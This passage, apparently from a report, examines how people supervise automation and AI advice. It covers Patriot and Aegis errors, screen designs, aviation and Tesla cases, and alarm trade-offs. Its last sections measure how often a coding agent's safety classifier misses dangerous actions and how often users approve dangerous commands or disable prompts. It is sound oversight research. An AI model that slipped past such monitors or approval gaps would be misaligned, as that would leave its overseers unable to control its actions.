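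Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. After that incident, commanders put the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The officer meant only to prepare, but the units below were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. This mode confusion bypassed the second look that standby was meant to allow, and the interceptor, with no missile to hit, struck the F-18.

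Hawley argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had cut training and put less experienced people in the crews. The training consisted largely of rote drills that led to a certificate, and it taught crews to trust the system without question. More hours of the same training would probably have made them defer to the system even more. Hawley considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

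The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 it had not made the training substantially longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. This is consistent with the laboratory experiments, where practice with one kind of failure did not protect people against another.

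Kahn and colleagues characterise the US Army's use of Patriot as biased towards the system and the US Navy's use of Aegis, an air-defence system for ships, as biased towards the human. They argue that organisations can use similar technology very differently, depending on their doctrine, procedures, training and certification. But putting more weight on human judgment has its own risk. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

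A few accidents can't show which service trains its operators better, particularly as the systems face different threats. Ballistic missiles may leave too little time for a person to judge each target, however well trained. But the accidents do illustrate why an organisation should measure both how often operators accept a system's errors and how often they reject its correct output. An Army course that taught crews only to doubt Patriot could have helped them avoid shooting down the Tornado but made them more likely to repeat the Vincennes crew's mistake.

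### Keeping the skill to work without AI

An operator who notices a wrong output may still have to do the task by hand. The clinical study cited earlier as evidence of skill loss (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in Poland in the three months before clinics introduced an AI tool and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648.

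Lost skill is a plausible cause, but the study did not randomly assign procedures to the months before or after the tool arrived, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have differed. If lost skill is the cause, the common remedy of occasional sessions with the AI switched off may not be enough, because the doctors still did hundreds of colonoscopies without AI after the tool arrived and their detection rate on those procedures fell. Such sessions also deprive patients of whatever benefit the AI provides.

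How well people can take over from a machine may depend on which part of the work it normally does. In the life-support simulation, Manzey and colleagues gave students one of three aids. All three diagnosed faults, but only the most automated one also carried out the response. When the students later worked without an aid, those who had used the less automated versions had become better at stabilising the system by hand, while those who had used the most automated one had not improved in the same way. All the groups kept their diagnostic skill, perhaps because they still had to check the aid's diagnoses. Designers who need people to be able to take over a task could therefore have them do part of it in normal operation, so that they practise every day.

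Simulators are the usual alternative and let people rehearse emergencies safely. But Hawley points out that human skill matters most in extreme situations, which are the hardest to reproduce in a simulator. An instructor can recreate past accidents, but the Patriot crews had trouble with events they had not seen before.

### Planting errors in routine work

Organisations can also plant errors in ordinary work, a practice sometimes called a reliance drill. Airport security has long done something similar. Software inserts an image of a weapon into an X-ray of real luggage and notifies the screener straight afterwards that the weapon was artificial.

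People stop noticing what they rarely see, so supervisors can plant errors to make them more frequent. Suppose an AI system errs in ten of 1,000 cases and a supervisor adds 20 cases with planted errors. The operator then encounters an error in about 3% of cases instead of 1%. Because this practice is ongoing, the operator does not have to remember a training session from last year.

Drills also let an organisation estimate the operator's catch rate. It can't otherwise know this rate, because errors that nobody notices don't appear in its records. If the operator finds 16 of the 20 planted errors, the best estimate is 80%, and about two of the ten real errors are getting through. But with only 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%, so the supervisor would need to combine results from several months or several operators.

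The estimate is accurate only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught most altered digits but missed most errors that took knowledge of the reporting rules to spot. A supervisor who planted only altered digits would think the checking worked well even though most of the harder errors got through. The best source of errors to plant is the system's own past mistakes, including those that operators missed at the time.

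Drills with planted errors need safeguards. Someone has to stop each planted error before it affects a patient or customer. Operators should know the system's real error rate, so that they don't come to distrust it as the participants who debugged the hotel-review AI did. The supervisor should also count how often operators reject correct output, because otherwise an operator could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

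The evidence for using such drills with AI is still mostly indirect and comes from short experiments, such as the one with missed alarms. A direct test would give some teams planted errors for several months, then compare how many real errors they and the other teams miss.

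## Which screen designs help people judge AI advice?

Operators have training and drills occasionally, but they use the screen for every decision. Researchers have mostly tested four additions to AI advice: an explanation, a confidence figure, a step that makes people think before they accept the advice, and a cue that flags doubtful items.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports an experiment on how people respond to AI advice shown on its own. In it, 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, participants gave up 94 of their 203 correct first answers (46%). When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong ones (42%). Because they were about as likely to abandon a correct answer as to fix a wrong one, a better screen design had plenty of room to help.

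### Explanations

Explanations can help people judge the reasoning behind AI advice only if explanations of wrong advice look different from explanations of right advice. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a user finds its explanation convincing in 90% of cases when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. A convincing explanation should then raise the user's confidence only from 80% to 81%. In practice, confidence may rise much further, because language models also write fluently about wrong answers. Welzel and Vincent (2026) argue in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* that users may take a consistent tone and a tidy structure as signs of expertise. Such users will accept more advice, both right and wrong.

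Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found this pattern among 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers. Participants read what a tutor had said to a student after a mathematics problem and judged whether it was effective praise, which should credit effort rather than talent. Each participant judged five sets of 20 items, with a different screen design for each set. GPT-4 gave the advice, and the researchers chose the items so that it was right on 16 in each set. The percentages below are averages over all 95 participants, calculated from the published group means.

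| What the screen added | Wrong where the AI was wrong | Wrong where the AI was right | Overall accuracy | Seconds per item (tutors, online workers) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (no AI) | 52.6% | 23.7% | 70.5% | 6.7, 7.2 |
| AI's verdict | 70.8% | 17.0% | 72.3% | 5.9, 6.9 |
| Verdict and written reasoning | 77.4% | 13.5% | 73.7% | 10.3, 11.9 |
| Verdict and highlighting | 72.4% | 15.0% | 73.5% | 11.1, 12.6 |
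| Verdict, reasoning and highlighting | 77.9% | 12.1% | 74.9% | 11.9, 12.1 |

Written reasoning increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance, and both effects were statistically significant. Because the AI was usually right, overall accuracy rose slightly, though the gain could be due to chance. By these figures, adding reasoning to the bare verdict improves accuracy only if the AI is right more than about two-thirds of the time. Participants also spent about three-quarters longer on each item when shown the reasoning. On every screen, they scored below the 80% they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

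The first row shows that the items the AI got wrong were hard for people too, so the bare verdict added about 18 percentage points of error there, not 71. People may also have trusted the AI more because its first five suggestions were always right. Similarly, *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the radiologists in the mammogram experiment described earlier saw ten correct suggestions before the test cases began.

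Defenders of explanations reply that explanations help when they make advice easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task. For example, if a chatbot says that a lease allows one month's notice, a tenant given a paragraph of legal reasoning still has to read the whole lease to check it, while a tenant given a link to the relevant clause can check in seconds. If checks like this left only 30% of wrong answers looking convincing, a convincing explanation would justify raising confidence from 80% to 92%.

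*AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which people relied on wrong answers most when they saw no explanation, less when they saw part of the AI's solution, and least when they saw all of it. Welzel and Vincent describe another in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources did more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. But language models sometimes invent sources, and a real source helps only if someone opens it.

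The timing of an explanation may also matter. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, and both groups rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after each problem. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

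The researchers then matched the explanation to the user's trust. Showing reasons for the AI's answer only when trust was below 5 cut under-reliance at those moments by 13% to 31%. Showing reasons against the answer only when trust was above 8 cut over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Doctors who saw supporting reasons every time made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none. Supporting reasons may have helped partly by slowing people down, since participants had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer.

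A product would need to estimate how much its user trusts it, which the researchers could not do reliably from behaviour alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes an alternative that adapts to the model's confidence, explaining other possible answers when confidence is low. This is easier to build, but it does not protect against errors the model makes with high confidence.

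### Displayed confidence

A confidence figure should help people decide when to follow the advice and when to prefer their own judgment. Suppose a doctor is right in 75 of 100 cases. An AI is right in 54 of the first 60 cases (90%) and 24 of the other 40 (60%), which makes 78 in all. If the AI displays these percentages accurately, the doctor can follow it in the first 60 cases and ignore it in the other 40, and will be right in 54 + 30 = 84 cases.

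This gain disappears if the AI displays 90% for every case, or if the cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for the doctor. A doctor who is right in only 60% of those 40 cases gets 54 + 24 = 78 cases right overall, no better than following all the advice.

Some evidence suggests that confidence figures help. In the experiment by Chen, Luo and Sra, participants saw the bare advice, then answered each question a third time with one of six kinds of support. Accuracy improved significantly among those who saw the AI's confidence beside an estimate of their own performance. It also improved with pictures that marked what the AI had relied on, but not with questions from the AI or a request to rate one's own confidence and the AI's. The paper's abstract lists written explanations among the designs that improved accuracy, but its results section reports no significant gain from them. With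 only 18 people per design, the experiment can't rank the six, and a third look at each question may have improved accuracy by itself.

A language model's answer is harder to label with a single figure, because it can contain several claims of varying reliability. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested uncertainty displays at three levels of detail on 192 people who had degrees but did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw either a bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a figure for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words.

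None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The most detailed one made people agree with the AI more often (73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% without uncertainty information), but agreement rose by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers. There were equal numbers of each, so the effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out. The diagram did not increase agreement, but it led people to open the answer's links less often (on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% without it) and to make fewer web searches. Some of them may have felt that the answer had already been checked.

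These results are a reason for caution about current displays, but they do not isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in content and format. The shading was based on the model's word probabilities, while the bar and the diagram showed confidence that the model had stated. The model was also often confident when it was wrong, which no display format can correct.

Wording can matter too. In earlier research cited by Villavicencio and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the system used the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." than when it expressed uncertainty impersonally.

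### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing doesn't require the model to detect its own errors. A screen can ask for the user's own answer first, hide the advice until the user requests it, or impose a pause. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than simple explanations did, but participants tended to like the more effective designs less. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help least.

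Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, especially among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

The content of the prompt may matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth had no prompt.

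People prompted to examine assumptions accepted flawed plans significantly less often than people prompted to imagine changes. Neither group differed significantly from the group without a prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence that either prompt is better than none. Participants rated the two prompts together as most helpful, but the combination had no clear advantage in catching errors.

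The paper's results are harder to interpret because its adjusted and unadjusted analyses conflict. The group that examined assumptions had the highest unadjusted accuracy of the four, but it was less accurate than the group with no prompt after adjustment for differences between people and tasks. People also did better on sound plans than on flawed ones in the unadjusted results, but the adjusted analysis shows the reverse. This could be because the researchers accidentally swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, in which case the adjusted results would favour the assumptions prompt.

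Making people pause before they decide can help them judge AI advice. When laypeople's trust was above 8, Srinivasan and Thomason showed them the AI's answer and made them wait ten seconds before deciding, which reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, a ten-second message saying the AI was "thinking", shown before the answer, did not help. This may be because people could consider the advice only during the first kind of wait, but the two waits also applied at different levels of trust, so other explanations are possible.

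Pauses take time that operators may not have. Pausing for ten seconds on each of 200 cases adds 33 minutes to a working day, while pausing on only the 20 most doubtful cases adds just over three minutes. Asking users for their own answer first also takes time, but it counters the tendency to defer to advice seen first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports this tendency in physicians as well as laypeople.

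### Pointing to doubtful items

If only some cases get extra attention, the screen has to identify them. Highlighting could do this if it marked the right things. In the experiment with tutors and online workers, highlighting had no significant effect on either kind of reliance, though people took several seconds longer per item. It marked the phrases that GPT-4 had labeled as good praise, so it drew attention to those rather than to where the AI might be wrong.

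The word shading tested by Villavicencio and colleagues marked words to which the model gave a low probability, which does not necessarily mean the facts were in doubt. When a model could use either "heart attack" or "myocardial infarction", it gives each a lower probability, even though they mean the same thing. It may also give a false dose a high probability and leave it unshaded. Users who treat unshaded words as safe will miss the error, like the students who missed mistakes that their word processor had not underlined.

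Cues can instead mark a whole recommendation as doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial posted in June. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI tools diagnosed six written cases. They could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each case, and the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, plus a traffic light and numerical rating for the specific case.

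The rating was the average from three models of different families. The trial's registration record, reproduced by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, names them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each was to state its confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

- red if it was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy
- orange if it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%
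- green only if it was 100%

For example, if the benchmark accuracy were 85%, ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% would average 80% and produce a red light. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 97% would average 99% and produce an orange one.

Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which screen each physician had used. Physicians could earn points for plausible diagnoses, for findings for or against those diagnoses, and for sensible next steps (Syfrah, 2026, which also reproduces the record). The final diagnosis carried the most points, 18 for the best answer and 9 for a reasonable one.

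The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the package helped, though the true benefit could be slight or substantial. If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, an earlier trial by the same research group, found that flawed recommendations lowered scores by 14.0 points on average over all six cases. The two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians, so comparing their results does not establish that the cues removed about half of the harm.

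### Which cue helped?

The trial can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light, because the same physicians saw both. The figure might have made them more careful with every recommendation, the light might have drawn their attention to the doubtful ones, or the two might have worked only together. The cues were also linked by design, because the figure set the threshold for a red light.

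It is unclear whether the benchmark figure should have helped, because it described ChatGPT's ordinary performance, but half of the recommendations in the trial contained planted errors. A physician who took a high figure literally would have trusted the recommendations too much.

To separate the effects of the cues, researchers would need four groups: one with neither cue, one with the figure, one with the light and one with both. If the two groups in the trial were of equal size, each had 36 physicians, so comparing any two of the four groups with about the same precision would take 144 physicians. The answer also matters because displaying a fixed accuracy figure takes almost no resources, while the traffic light requires ratings from three models for every recommendation.

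### When the light is green and the advice is wrong

A green light appears on wrong advice if all three models are fully confident in the same mistake. This can happen because models from different families share many errors. One of the three, GPT-5.1, also supplied the advice, so it is not an independent check. A physician who sees green has less reason to look for the error and may miss one they would have caught without the light.

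In an invented example, physicians catch 50 of 100 wrong recommendations without a light. With one, they catch 80% of the errors marked red or orange (doubtful) but only 20% of those marked green. If the light marks 80 of the 100 errors as doubtful, they catch 64 + 4 = 68. If it marks only 40, they catch 32 + 12 = 44, fewer than without the light. The light helps only if it marks more than half of the errors as doubtful.

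The trial may overstate how well such a light works in practice, because the researchers planted the errors. A model asked to rate a recommendation may easily detect a planted mistake. Errors that models make themselves are harder to detect, since at least one model has already missed them and others may miss them for the same reason.

Reserving green for an average of 100% makes false reassurance less common. But orange then covers everything from just above the benchmark accuracy to 99%, so a physician learns little from it. The registered design kept a standard safety warning on the screen even under a green light. A warning that appears every time seems unlikely to fully offset a signal that this particular answer is safe.

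The average gain of 7.6 points doesn't show how physicians respond to a false green light. Each case came with one prepared recommendation, so comparing colours within the trial also means comparing different cases. A direct test would show every physician the same wrong recommendation, with a green light for half of them and no light for the rest.

### A screen for a diagnostic tool

Suppose a 68-year-old patient has shortness of breath, and a hospital wants its doctors to use an AI system's diagnosis without simply accepting it. A screen based on the evidence above could take the doctor through these steps:

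1. The screen shows the patient's history, test results and X-ray without any advice. The doctor enters heart failure as the most likely diagnosis, with 60% confidence. Doctors defer more when they see the recommendation first, and the entry also gives the hospital a record of what they would have decided alone.
2. The AI's recommendation, pneumonia, appears beside its record on similar patients at this hospital, such as "correct in 78 of the last 100". A local record is a better guide than a benchmark score, because it covers the hospital's own patients and equipment.
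3. An amber marker appears if the system's confidence is below a threshold that the hospital has tested on its own cases. There is no green marker, so the screen never vouches for a wrong answer. Recommendations without a marker carry the words "not confirmed", since people may otherwise take the absence of a warning as approval.
4. The screen lists the main evidence for and against pneumonia. A shadow on the X-ray and a fever support it, while swollen legs and a blood test that suggests strain on the heart count against it. Each item opens the original image or result, which makes checking quick. The opposing evidence is there because a list of supporting reasons can make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive.
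5. Because the doctor and the AI disagree, the screen asks which finding or further test would settle the matter. The doctor orders an ultrasound scan of the heart. The question also appears whenever there is an amber marker, and in a random one in 20 of the remaining cases, because a doctor and an AI can agree on the same mistake. Most cases skip it, which saves time.
6. The doctor enters a final diagnosis, which can be heart failure, pneumonia or both. Rejecting the recommendation takes no more clicks than accepting it, since the emissions experiment found that people let more errors stand when correcting them took extra work. The hospital later compares the first answer, the advice and the final answer with the confirmed diagnosis.

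If the first step takes 15 seconds in each of 40 daily cases and the question in step 5 takes 30 seconds in ten of them, the screen adds 15 minutes to a doctor's day. Asking for the doctor's own answer first and linking to the original evidence have the best support. The amber marker's usefulness is less certain because it depends on whether the hospital's confidence threshold flags enough real errors. The hospital could test the whole sequence by randomly giving half its doctors the recommendation alone, then comparing how often each group abandons a correct first diagnosis and how often it corrects a wrong one.

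## How should an interface support someone supervising automation?

With the diagnostic screen, nothing happens to the patient until the doctor decides. Other systems, such as an aircraft on autopilot, a car that steers itself or an AI agent that edits files and sends messages, act on their own while a person watches and may step in. If the person supervising does nothing, the machine's decision stands, so the interface has to show when to act as well as what to do.

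### What the operator needs to know

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) reports that operators need access to a system's intent, function, status and limits. For example, if a car that steers itself brakes on what looks like a clear road, the driver needs to know that it has detected a lorry joining from the right, that it will stay in its lane, and that it cannot handle the roadworks half a mile ahead. Without knowing why the car braked, the driver can't tell whether it responded sensibly or malfunctioned.

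Limits are the hardest of these to display. A system can warn its operator as it nears the limits of the conditions its designers planned for, but Larwood and colleagues note that these limits can be difficult to detect. For example, a car with a good map can warn the driver well before a motorway ends, but low sun can disable its camera without notice. Designers can also leave a safety margin by making the system cope with somewhat worse conditions than they expect.

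Displays must also be steady enough to read. In a hypothetical example by Larwood and colleagues, an AI system recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers, and small changes in its input keep changing the order. A controller may start ignoring the recommendations, or follow one before having time to understand it. One remedy is hysteresis, which uses a different threshold for switching in each direction. A light that turns green above 50% and red below it will flicker when the value hovers around 50%. If it turns green only above 55% and red only below 45%, it won't change while the value stays between those thresholds.

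Long quiet periods make intervention harder even with a good display. Attention and skill fade, and an operator who has done nothing for an hour must work out what is going on before acting. Operators are also most likely to be needed when conditions are unusually difficult. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* described this problem in 1983.

Scheduled checks can replace constant watching when the machine can wait. AI agents often take 30 steps over 10 to 30 minutes, and many show the user a result only at the end. Suppose each of 30 steps takes 20 seconds and the agent makes a mistake at step 8. If the user finds it at the end, redoing 23 steps takes almost eight minutes. If the user checks after every ten steps, redoing three steps takes one minute, but the extra checks also take time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks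 where they minimise expected total time. In a test with 48 people, these checks shortened tasks by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The gain depends on how often the agent errs, so a more reliable agent would need fewer checks.

### Mode confusion in the cockpit

Pilots have to know at every moment what the automation is doing, because an aircraft cannot pause while they check. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. French investigators thought the crew had probably confused two descent modes. The same knob set either an angle or a rate of descent, depending on the mode. The display showed "-3.3" for an angle of 3.3 degrees and "-33" for a rate of 3,300 feet per minute. At approach speed, a 3.3-degree angle corresponds to about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft descended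 roughly four times as fast as intended. Airbus later changed the display to show the rate with four digits, which made the two modes much harder to confuse.

Automation can also change mode by itself. In 2009, ice made the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 inconsistent, and the autopilot switched off. The same fault disabled the protection that normally stops an Airbus pilot from stalling the aircraft (flying at so steep an angle to the airflow that the wings lose lift). One pilot kept pulling the nose up, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic with 228 people on board.

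The stall warning sounded for almost a minute, but according to the French investigators' final report, the crew never identified the stall. One reason may be that the warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the system to accept as valid. When the pilot responded correctly by lowering the nose, the speed reading became valid again and the warning came back. Kahn and colleagues also point to the many other alerts and to the possibility that routine automation had eroded the pilots' skills.

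### Airbus, Boeing and the last word

Airbus and Boeing divide authority between pilot and automation differently. Airbus uses hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed in normal operation. For example, an A320 will not bank beyond 67 degrees. Boeing uses soft limits, which warn or resist but let the pilot continue. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel becomes harder to turn beyond 35 degrees of bank, but the pilot can still turn it with enough force.

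Hard limits protect against a startled pilot's mistake, while soft limits let the pilot exceed them in an emergency that the designers did not foresee. A hard limit depends on accurate sensor data, and pilots who rely on it may be unprepared when it stops working, as in Flight 447. A soft limit depends on the pilot interpreting the warning correctly. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both approaches work when a manufacturer applies them consistently and explains them to pilots. Both companies' aircraft have very good safety records, which broadly supports this conclusion, but the effect of the limits can't be separated from that of other differences between the aircraft.

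Boeing departed from its usual approach with the 737 MAX by adding MCAS, software that lowered the nose automatically when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but the original MCAS used only one at a time. False readings set it off on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both crashed, killing 346 people in all.

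Indonesia's accident investigators described in their 2019 report what the Lion Air pilots had to work with:

| What the crew had | What the crew did not have |
| --- | --- |
| A shaking control column, which signals an approaching stall | Any description of MCAS in the flight manual |
| Warnings that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed | A message that the two angle sensors disagreed |
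| A nose that kept dropping after they corrected it | A message that MCAS was causing this |

Boeing had intended the message about the angle sensors to be standard, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional display. Pilots of earlier 737s could interrupt automatic nose-down movement of the tail surface by pulling back on the control column, but this familiar remedy did not interrupt MCAS.

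The day before the crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With the help of an extra pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that moved the tail surface and landed safely. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) compared this flight with the two crashes and found, as Kahn and colleagues recount, that the pilots responded differently on each flight and not as Boeing had assumed. It also noted that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the dropping nose without the other alerts that a failed sensor would set off.

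Better information might have saved the Lion Air flight, but it did not prevent the second crash, which happened after Boeing and the US aviation regulator had told pilots how to respond. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the crew switched off the motor but could not move the tail surface with the hand wheel. The electric controls later worked again, and the nose dropped again. Boeing therefore eventually changed the automation as well as the manual and the training, and fixed the missing alert. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and leaves the pilot enough control to overcome it.

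### Keeping drivers ready to take over

Drivers get far less training than pilots and may have only seconds to react. In a partly automated car, the system steers and keeps its distance from other traffic, but the driver has to watch the road at all times. Manufacturers monitor drivers' attention mainly through steering-wheel sensors and cameras. Steering-wheel sensors measure the slight twisting force of a hand on the wheel. They are cheap, but they can't detect that a driver is looking at a phone, and some drivers have defeated them by hanging a weight on the wheel. Cameras use infrared light to track the driver's head and eyes. They can detect a glance at a phone, but not a driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else.

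Takeover experiments measure how long drivers need to resume control after a request. In a simulator study published in 2013, Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted faster but made worse decisions. In a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers resumed control at 70 miles per hour with no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and tended to take longer if they had been reading. At that speed, a car travels roughly 800 metres in 26 seconds. A warning timed for the average driver would leave the slowest far too little time.

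In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 experiments, Bo Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had practised a takeover before, and when the takeover request included sound or vibration. Drivers holding a phone or tablet took longer. These results are more useful for designing requests than for understanding crashes in today's partly automated cars, because a system that fails to detect a lorry will not request a takeover, and the driver has to notice the danger unaided.

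### What happened with Autopilot

Tesla's partly automated Autopilot system originally relied on steering-wheel sensing. Even Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, found it hard to stay attentive. In an email quoted by Kahn and colleagues, he described missing motorway exits after becoming absorbed in emails and calls.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, examined nearly 1,000 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was reportedly in use. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently contributed, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not keep drivers engaged enough. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds before impact. Many of these drivers should have had time to brake, so a system that got them to look up could have helped.

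In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automated steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate. Kahn and colleagues note that the update came with no training and that drivers could ignore its written instructions.

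In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver had Autopilot on and was reaching for a dropped phone. Two months later NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also requires supervision. California's motor vehicle regulator ruled in December 2025 that the name "Autopilot" was misleading, and by February 2026 Tesla had stopped using it in marketing there. The name is in a sense part of the interface, because it affects how much supervision drivers expect to provide.

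Crash counts alone do not show whether partial automation makes driving safer, because they do not account for how far people drive with and without it. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation compared crash rates and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW models with different equipment. In 2024 they reported no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as automatic emergency braking. The same year, the institute rated the safeguards on 14 partly automated systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

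Stronger reminders may not solve the problem, because people can learn to respond to them without staying attentive. In another of the institute's studies, 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month learned to respond to attention reminders quickly enough to avoid stronger alerts, and often went back to what they had been doing.

### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

Alarms have a further difficulty when the fault they detect is rare. Suppose an alarm catches 95% of faults and sounds falsely in 5% of normal hours, and faults occur in one hour in 1,000. Over 10,000 hours:

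- There are 10 hours with a fault, and the alarm sounds in 9.5 of them on average.
- There are 9,990 normal hours, and the alarm sounds in about 500 of them.
- The alarm is right 9.5 times out of 509, or about 2% of the time.

An operator who learns from experience will come to expect a false alarm. One false alarm about every 20 hours may still be tolerable if each alarm takes a minute to check. But a control room with 100 such alarms would have about five false ones every hour, and a real fault can set off several alarms at once.

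Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. Requiring two sensors to agree has a similar effect. If their errors are independent, both sound falsely in only 0.25% of normal hours, so the combined alarm is right about 27% of the time when it sounds, but it misses nearly 10% of faults instead of 5%. A designer can catch some of these missed faults by showing a quiet notice when only one sensor signals a fault and sounding the alarm when both do.

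Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports measurements of the same trade-off. The coding agent's classifier first ran a quick check that blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous ones. A slower second check of everything the first had flagged cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first check would stop nine of them along with about 850 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its blocks would be right. The two checks together would stop eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so about one block in six would be right. Using both checks seems clearly better if a person has to review every blocked action, but less clearly so if a missed action could destroy a company's data. The miss rates are rough because they come from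 only 52 real dangerous actions.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

Many agents ask for the user's approval before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are harmless and deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they push back when a decision seems worth their attention.

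To test whether people reject dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers rejected just six commands that auto mode had missed. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

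Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since even fresh testers approved most of the dangerous commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer would. Anthropic also ran the test on its own product and had an interest in showing that automated review works. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

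Other users turn the prompts off. The Decoder reports that new Claude Code users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users do so more often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user enough. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user is approving whatever that file contains.

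### Every action, risky actions or fewer permissions

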